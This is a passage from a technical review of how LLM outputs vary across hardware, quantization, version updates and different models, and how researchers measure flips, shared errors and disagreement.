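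The replies varied far more than the scores. With BF16, this model wrote different text on different setups for over 90% of MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% with FP32. In one example, the model's next word on one setup was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On another setup it was "have", by 46.65% to 46.64%, and everything after that word could then differ. Near-ties like this are common in reasoning models, which also write much more text and so have more chances to diverge. On AIME, reply length had a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens for each reasoning model.

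Users of a hosted model cannot control any of this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes the varying outputs to changes in the number of other people using the service. Their requests change the batch size, which changes the order of the additions. It rejects the common explanation that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. Yuan and colleagues mention the scheduling of parallel work as a cause, but their experiments varied the batch size and the hardware, so their measurements also fit the batch-size explanation.

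The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies with ordinary software, but with the fixed order all 1,000 replies matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar change to the serving program SGLang, which reduced the number of different outputs in 50 trials from as many as 18 to one. Yuan and colleagues instead store a model's numbers in 16 bits and calculate in 32. Fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged with this method, which used 34% less memory than full FP32.

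These remedies make a test repeatable, but they don't remove the near-ties. With a fixed order of addition, the same word wins every time. A very small change to the model could still let the other word win.

### Compressed copies

Companies often make such small changes on purpose. Quantization stores each of a model's parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. Developers usually check the compressed copy by comparing its benchmark score with the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that this check can miss many changed answers. They applied six quantization methods, mostly to Llama 2 and Yi chat models, and tested the results on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

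The two kinds of change nearly cancel out, even though damage to a model should spoil right answers more easily than it repairs wrong ones. A four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance with the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's most probable option and the next. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average margin for Llama 2 70B was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. The wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones.

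Suppose a model with these rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression makes 30 right answers wrong and changes about 53 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 change to the correct option, the model gains about 18 right answers. Its score falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third usually change to the correct option, because the remaining options are not equally likely, and this brings the scores before and after compression even closer.

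Flips were more common on tasks that require several steps. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, 12% to 30% of results changed, compared with 2% to 4% on trivia questions. Some of the GSM8K changes might have happened without compression, because rounding alone can easily change the course of a long reply. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper about small models that choose an option in one step, describes a stricter way of counting. Researchers first measure how many answers change when they restart the model, change the batch size or use different serving software. They then attribute to compression only the flips beyond that number.

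Dutta and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length. Compression probably changes the text of those models' replies more, since long replies contain many near-ties and dropping to 4 bits disturbs the numbers more than a new batch size does. Their final answers may change less than their text, because different reasoning can lead to the same answer.

Since a compressed copy is meant to behave like the original, Dutta and colleagues argue that developers should measure how much its behavior differs from the original's, as well as how good it is. They recommend counting flips or calculating KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two measures ranked the compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.981. Copies with many flips also did worse in conversation, though that test had only 80 two-turn questions and GPT-4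 judged the responses.

### Negative flips after an update

A new version is supposed to differ from the old one, so counting every change would penalise improvements. The changes that hurt users are negative flips, from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict them. They define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong:

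negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right)

In the example of the company with 1,000 test questions, the old version got 800 right and the new one got 60 of those wrong, so the rate is 60/800 = 7.5%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 6%, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of open-weight models, released between December 2023 and April 2025. They added the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case because the new model was so much stronger. Of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams, GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP test the writing of short programs. The table gives the average accuracy gain in points, then the negative flip rate on each benchmark in percent.

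| Update | Average gain | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 4 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B | 6 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3 | 7 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B to Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

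One of Qwen3's negative flips on GSM8K is a question about Judy, who teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 counted 25 + 8 = 33 classes and correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 misread the question as one class each weekday, so it counted 5 + 8 = 13 classes and, with correct arithmetic, answered $2,925.

The change in accuracy is a poor guide to the number of flips. On GSM8K, Gemma improved by 35.6 points but failed 32 of the 657 problems it used to solve. Mistral improved by 12.7 points but failed 132 of 559. On MMLU-Pro, the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 18 of 3,000 questions, but 277 right answers became wrong, so about 259 wrong ones must have become right.

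The highest negative flip rates need careful interpretation because the old versions had low scores. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen2.5 got 147 of 448 right, or 33%. A model that knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score, and about two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. If the next version knew the same answers and guessed again on the rest, it would lose three quarters of the lucky ones. The negative flip rate would be about 51%, even though the model had forgotten nothing. The actual rate was 41.5%. Mistral's rate on MATH was 55.2%, but the old version had solved only 449 of up to 5,000 problems.

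### Looking for a warning sign

If developers could tell which answers an update was likely to make worse, they could have a person check those answers or use the old version for them. Sheng and Lu tested seven kinds of signal for predicting this. Three use only one version of the model: its confidence, the gap between its two highest-scoring options, and how widely its attention spreads over the prompt. The other four compare the old and new versions' internal states and their probabilities for the answer options, for a whole reply, and for each possible next token.

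For a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability of the chosen option. For a longer reply y with T tokens to a prompt x, it is the average log-probability of the tokens:

confidence = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Likelihood drift compares the two versions' confidence in the same reply, measured as log-probability per token. For a reply that the new version wrote, the drift is the new version's confidence minus the old version's. If the new version gives each token a probability of 0.8 and the old one gives each 0.5, the drift is log 0.8 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.47. A large drift means that the old version would have been unlikely to write that reply.

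Sheng and Lu scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. They started with the new version's confidence, then checked whether adding another signal improved the prediction on questions held back for testing. The table shows the range across the five updates.

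| Benchmark | AUROC with confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 to 0.85 | not used |
| GPQA | 0.65 to 0.74 | not used |
| GSM8K | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

Confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro and was usually enough on GSM8K. On MATH and the programming tasks, likelihood drift and the comparison of next-token probabilities often helped, but not for every update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works when the whole answer depends on one choice, while a long reply can read smoothly and still contain a fatal mistake.

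The old version's low confidence in an answer predicted a negative flip fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores from 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, which is not much better than chance, so negative flips were not simply the answers the old version was least confident in.

No signal worked everywhere in these results, but they give weaker support for the broader claim that no such signal exists, because HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update. For Mistral, likelihood drift alone scored 0.54, with an uncertainty range of 0.34 to 0.76, so the signal could be anything from misleading to quite good.

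A bigger problem is that these scores cover only questions the old version got right. When such a question has a single correct answer, any change in the final answer is a negative flip, so a tester can find the flips just by comparing answers. This is why comparing the two versions' option probabilities gave almost perfect scores on MMLU-Pro, between 0.94 and 1.00. Sheng and Lu recognise that this measure is closely tied to the change it would predict, and report it separately. Only the programming tasks avoid the problem, because two different programs can both be correct.

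In ordinary use, nobody knows which of the old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, so it no longer singles out the flips. The scores for some measures that compare the two versions fell less. On HumanEval, the score for likelihood drift fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5.

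Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. The best result came from Gemma on HumanEval, where this repaired five of 17 negative flips (29.4%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of three programs out of 164. They had chosen the signal after seeing the results. In the other two cases, sending questions back either made no difference to accuracy or lowered it by 0.3 points, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly.

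The models had to be open-weight because the signals require access to their internal numbers, and all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Sheng and Lu turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Each version gave one greedy answer per question, and Sheng and Lu call the resulting flips deterministic. But Yuan and colleagues had tested two of the same models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that their accuracy on mathematics problems varied by nearly 1 point when only the hardware or batch size changed. The negative flip rate of 5.2% on MATH could therefore include some answers that would have changed without an update. Running the old version twice on different setups would show how many answers change that way.

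### Separating real changes from luck

A single answer from each version cannot show whether a flip is real. Suppose both versions have an 80% chance of getting a question right, and the tester samples one answer from each. A negative flip will appear 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, although nothing has changed. Over many such questions, the negative flip rate would be 20% if measured only on the questions the old version got right.

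Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asks each question repeatedly and uses the reliable change index to decide whether the difference is larger than the measurement error. The study covers two of Sheng and Lu's updates, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Each of the four models answers every question ten times at temperature 0.7, which makes 80,000 answers. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers from the old and new versions on one question, the index is

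RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S

where S is the typical size of a difference due to measurement error alone. To find it, the tester first calculates each model's standard error:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of that model's shares across all questions. The reliability r measures how well the differences between questions would repeat in a new set of answers, where 1 means they would repeat perfectly. The usual way to combine the two models' errors is S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²). An index below −1.96 counts as a reliable deterioration and one above 1.96 as a reliable improvement.

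For example, if both models have an SD of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.95, each SEM is about 0.089 and S is about 0.126. If a question drops from 8 right answers out of 10 to 6, its index is about −1.6, so the change could easily be luck. If it drops to 5, the index is about −2.4 and the deterioration counts as reliable.

The index still produces false alarms. If an update changed nothing, about 2.5% of questions (50 out of 2,000) would seem reliably worse by chance. The formula also uses the same standard error for every question. In sets of ten answers, the share of right answers typically varies by about 0.16 if the model is right half the time, but only 0.07 if it is right 95% of the time. The index is therefore too sensitive on uncertain questions and not sensitive enough on those the model nearly always gets right. It also needs 20 answers per question, where a simple comparison needs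 two, and it measures a change only after it has happened, whereas Sheng and Lu wanted to predict one.

### Differences nobody thought to test for

A benchmark can reveal only the kinds of change its questions cover. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used language models to find differences without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model described how each pair of replies differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group in a sentence such as "model A uses more tables". A judge model then tested each sentence on 500 new prompts.

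The judge's verdicts produce two scores. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour distinguishes the two replies. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour appears in the reply of the model predicted to show it. Both scores are necessary because a difference can be rare but perfectly reliable. One test used a copy of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. The statement that this copy gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. The method also found that the copy's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

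The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A preview version from September 2025 used more tables and headings, while the stable version was more conversational. A simple count confirmed the result for tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of replies with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A change like this could break a program that expects plain text, as GPT-4's formatting marks did in 2023, even if it doesn't affect any benchmark score.

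Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The two methods did about equally well. The autoencoder tended to find details, such as more vertical bars and hyphens, where the language model described tables.

The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user was a woman, and both methods missed this assumption when comparing the copy with the original. They did report that the copy's replies were shorter and poorer, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and it rarely showed even on those. Prompts about clothes or family might have worked better, but a tester would have to suspect the assumption before choosing them. The approach also depends on the judge and cannot count the differences it misses.

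### Tests before a release

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model must decide whether to adopt new versions of it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that the company write down in advance what its product requires of the model. For a programming assistant, the requirements might be that more than 95% of the generated database code passes its tests, that all JSON output is valid, and that no code has a known security fault. The company tests each requirement separately, so a better average cannot hide a failure in one of them. If the new version fails a requirement, the company reviews the problem before switching, and may change its prompts or use another model.

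In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through Anthropic's website, running each prompt three to five times. The code for databases and logins was fairly stable, but the structured outputs were not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra data. Either change could break a product even if the code itself was good.

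The trial is much weaker evidence of unannounced updates. One function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests on one day and failed one of them the next, which the researchers took as a hint that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the change in result. They cite GPT-4's decline in 2023 as drift without a version change, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou had compared two versions that OpenAI offered separately. They also give a better example from Anthropic's account of faults in 2025, when a routing error affected up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 while the model's name stayed the same.

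Chishti and colleagues leave open how many runs a release test needs. Five successes in a row give little reassurance, because a prompt that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five runs about once in twenty attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs without a failure. No number of runs can prove that a model will never produce a security fault. After 300 clean runs, the true fault rate could still be about 1%.

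The old version should go through the same tests at about the same time. If both versions miss the thresholds, the new version's failure doesn't show that the update made anything worse, and the thresholds may be too strict for a system that varies from run to run. This comparison is possible only while the provider offers the old version. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

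## Different models with similar scores

Two versions of one model can have similar scores and still disagree on many questions, and so can models from different companies. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Some pairs with similar accuracy disagreed on about two thirds of the questions. Each disagreement reveals at least one error, as it would between two compilers. But models also make many of the same mistakes, and comparing their answers cannot reveal those.

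### Disagreement behind equal scores

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Yang and Wang took existing model answers from MMLU-Pro's creators and from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models in the same way. For every pair of models, they calculated the share of questions the two models answered differently.

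| Pairs of models | Disagreement on MMLU-Pro (%) | Disagreement on GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16 to 76 | 17 to 70 |
| Similar accuracy | 16 to 66 | 17 to 65 |
| Both above 60% accuracy | 16 to 38 | 17 to 32 |

Yang and Wang conclude that the models differ systematically in how they represent and reason about information. They rule out random noise because they used fixed prompts and had the models always choose the most likely token. Rounding can still change some answers under those conditions, as the comparisons of one model with itself showed, and Yang and Wang report no repeat runs. But rounding probably changes too few multiple-choice answers to explain disagreement on a third of the questions.

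### When models label data for research

Researchers increasingly use models to label texts that would take people months to read. To find out whether the choice of model affects the findings, Yang and Wang repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the human labellers.

The MORE trial tested a reading programme on 5,494 pupils in 30 American primary schools. The programme had an effect of 0.44 on the essay scores given by trained graders. The effect was also positive when each of eight models scored the essays, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. Scores from gpt-oss-120B matched the graders' scores best but did not give the effect closest to the original.

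The other study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it. Gemma had come closest to the human result on the essays, so a model close to the human result on one labelling task could be far from it on the other. Crowd workers supplied the original labels, and whether a report credits an official is partly a matter of judgement. The re-analysis therefore shows that the finding depends on the labeller, but it does not show which labeller is right.

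A simulation by Yang and Wang shows why high accuracy doesn't prevent this. They simulated 10,000 patients for whom a new drug raises the risk of a side effect by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and three labellers who recorded which patients had the side effect.

| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy (%) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0 | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses side effects in treated patients | 93.6 | 0.37 |
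| Mostly misses side effects in untreated patients | 93.8 | 1.43 |

The two accurate labellers produced worse estimates than the careless one, and their estimates were off in opposite directions. The quality of an estimate depends on whether the labeller's mistakes are related to the thing under study, which an accuracy score does not measure.

### What disagreement proves

Let e₁ and e₂ be two models' error rates on questions with one right answer, and let d be their disagreement rate. Every question with different answers includes at least one error, so

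e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

and the average error of the two models is at least d/2. Two models that disagree on 66% of questions must be wrong on at least 33% of them on average, so the widest disagreements in the first table come from weak models. In the Russian study, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on 50% of the news items. If each item has one right label, these two models mislabelled at least a quarter of them on average.

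Equal scores only loosely limit how often two models disagree. If each model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 questions. They disagree on none if they give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, and on 40 if their errors fall on different questions.

Agreement does not set a similar upper limit on error, since two models that give the same answers to all 100 questions could be right on all of them or wrong on all of them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine.

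To get an upper limit, the tester must assume how often models make the same mistake. The traditional assumption is that they err independently. Suppose two models each get 70% of ten-option questions right and otherwise pick a wrong option at random. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and both give the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3 / 9 = 1%, so they disagree on the other 50%. At 75% accuracy they would disagree on about 43%. The better models in Yang and Wang's comparison disagreed on at most 38% of MMLU-Pro, so they are more alike than independent models would be.

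### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

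*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested program.

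Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university does not explain these faults.

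Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had rejected the assumption that program versions fail independently, but only for the one problem they tested. They concluded that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless.

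Programs and models can also fail on the same inputs without sharing a misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each has a 60% chance of answering any question in the hard half correctly, independently of the other. Each scores 80%. They are both wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of all questions, twice the 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% expected from their scores alone.

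*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

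Majority votes among three of these programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of that 387. Without it, the average for a single program was 173. So voting protected well against one bad program but much less against a fault that several programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting is achieved in practice, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of that possible with independent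 failures.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Multiple-choice questions let researchers check whether models choose the same wrong answer, which is stronger evidence of a shared mistake than failing the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made this check using the published answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and of 71 models on HELM.

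| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong (%) | 42 | 60 |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random (%) | 13 | 33 |
| Added by a shared developer (points) | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Added by a shared architecture (points) | 7.6 | not available |
| Added when one model's accuracy is one standard deviation higher (points) | about 1.4 | about 5.5 |

The last three rows come from a statistical model that includes all these factors together. Agreement rises further when both models are accurate. Models from different developers can also make nearly identical errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

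Random choice among wrong options is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models with nothing in common in their training could still choose the same one.

The effect of accuracy matters most for the future because it suggests that better models will be less useful as checks on one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Faulty answer keys may cause part of this trend. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors will come from questions where the key is wrong, and good models should give the same answers to those questions.

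Using models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the models always fail together. On a mixture of tests, the correlation was 0.528 within a company's family of models and 0.459 between families. On harder questions, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380.

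Pairwise correlations also understate how often every model fails. In a larger pool of 67 models, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 17 problems are involved. When every model fails on a problem, a vote among them cannot give the right answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation buys so little. Suppose two models judge whether statements are true, and they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false ones. If ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share of false statements that both accept is

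p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false statements, the share that both accept is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so using somewhat more accurate models can help more than using models that differ more.

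Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations by averaging within and between families of open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal numbers. Both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the small advantage of mixing families disappeared.

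They also detected some shared errors without an answer key by adding a metamorphic relation. The tester asks both models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one. On three collections of statements, this method proved that at least 2% to 11% of the statements accepted by both models were false. The true share was 8% to 37%. Most of the rest were consistent errors, in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Metamorphic tests also miss these errors.

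### Ten programs for one task

Disagreement can also warn a developer that a model has written a faulty program. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ask a model to write several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs that the model writes independently, X a random input and f the correct function. Incoherence is the chance that the two programs give different results, and error is the chance that one program gives a wrong result:

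I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

E = P(Π₁(X) ≠ f(X))

Two different results cannot both be right, so I ≤ 2E. This is the same d/2 bound, applied to two samples from one model instead of to two models. If the programs ever disagree, the model's error on the task is above zero.

Suppose that on every input, nine out of ten programs agree and the tenth gives a different result. Two programs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so the average error must be at least half that, or 9%. The actual error is 10% if the nine are right, which is close to the bound, but 90% if only the tenth is right.

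Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on the short programming tasks of MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the team ran them on 1,000 inputs made by the kind of mutation that Spiess and colleagues used for neighbouring inputs. These are the averages across models, in percent:

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30 | 11 |
| Incoherence | 12 | 6 |
| Tasks with errors that disagreement detected | 69 | 66 |
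| Error on tasks with no disagreement | 19 | 5 |

According to the paper's summary, the method detects about two thirds of incorrect programs, but the figures are for tasks. A detected task may have nine right programs and one wrong one, and disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. The method misses a task when all ten programs make the same mistake, or when none of the inputs exposes a difference. On MBPP, the average incoherence of 12% guarantees only that the error is at least 6%, a fifth of the actual error.

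Using more programs per task detects more of the tasks with errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81% because the programs became more varied, though more random sampling may also introduce new errors.

The researchers' claim that the method has no false positives holds only if every input has one correct result. If the task is to find the most common letter in a word, with no rule for ties, two correct programs can return different letters for "noon". Csmith had to avoid the same problem when generating C programs.

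Ranking the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by actual errors (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). The measure could therefore replace an answer key for comparing models like these, but it would be a poor training target because a model that always wrote the same wrong program would get a perfect score.

Agreement among repeated answers can be just as misleading outside programming. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA questions, asking each one 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller, exploratory comparison found that GPT and Claude models shared some of these errors.

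### Different reasoning or different mistakes

Two models can disagree even when they reason the same way. For example, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 used the same method on the question about Judy's dance classes, but Qwen3 misread the question. Models can also use different methods and reach the same answer.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal activations of 16 open-weight models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They used CKA, which is 1 when the problems form the same pattern in two models' activations and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

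| Compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that most models failed | 0.897 |
| Problems that most models solved | 0.830 |
| Pairs of models giving the same answer | 0.906 |
| Pairs of models giving different answers | 0.951 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |

A model processes text in a series of layers. Usama and Chang place the decision at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will be right. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but then reason differently. They also suggest that models fail in similar ways and succeed in different ways, except in mathematics, where similarity was higher on the problems that most models solved (0.89 against 0.76). They think this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, an explanation they came up with after seeing the result.

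The evidence for different reasoning is weak. Untrained models, which cannot reason, were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high CKA may reflect little more than a shared design. CKA can also rise when a group contains few problems, and the paper does not give the sizes of the same-answer and different-answer groups. The low similarity after the decision is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 0.917 for the similarity of deep layers. Late layers also prepare the next token, and the models divide text into different tokens, so their late layers could differ even if the models had reached the same conclusion in the same way.

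Usama and Chang took their measurements at the last token of the problem, before the models had written anything. If a model works through a problem in writing, most of the reasoning that could differ from another model's comes after that point.

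## The same task in C++, Java and Python

Most of the programs in the earlier tests were in Python, including those that Spiess and colleagues ran on neighbouring inputs. A team that works in C++ or Java needs to know whether the findings and tests carry over to those languages. Results so far suggest that strong models do about equally well in the common languages. Reusing a test takes more care, because a rewrite that is harmless in Python can break a C++ program.

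### Fifteen kinds of pair

In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of programs and asked whether both programs do the same thing. A differential tester would run the programs to find out, but the models had to judge from the code. The programs come from programming contests, where a website runs each submission on a set of tests. For each contest problem, the researchers randomly chose two solutions that passed and one that failed in each of C++, Java and Python. They combined these nine programs into 15 kinds of pair to make the PolyHuman dataset.

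| | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Two passing solutions, labelled equivalent | 3 kinds | 3 kinds |
| One passing and one failing, labelled not equivalent | 3 kinds | 6 kinds |

The last cell has six kinds because the failing program can be in either language of a pair. The main experiment used 500 problems, so each model judged 7,500 pairs.

The labels depend on the contest tests and can be wrong. Two passing solutions may differ on an input that no test covers, or print different answers to a problem that has several correct ones. A submission also fails if it runs out of time or memory, so a correct but slow program is labelled as different from a fast one.

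An earlier benchmark, *EquiBench* (2025), tests whether models can judge if two programs are equivalent. It has 2,400 pairs of programs in Python, C, CUDA (for graphics processors) and x86-64 assembly (a readable form of a processor's instructions). This task is in one way harder than output prediction, because the model must consider every possible input instead of one. But some of the Python pairs differ only in their variable names, so a model can do well on them by judging resemblance. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 91% of the pairs in that group correctly, compared with 82% in a group of independently written programs of similar length. In PolyHuman, by contrast, people wrote all the programs independently.

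### Constant answers

Sun and colleagues tested o4-mini and eight open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. These are the accuracies of six of them on pairs in the same language, in percent:

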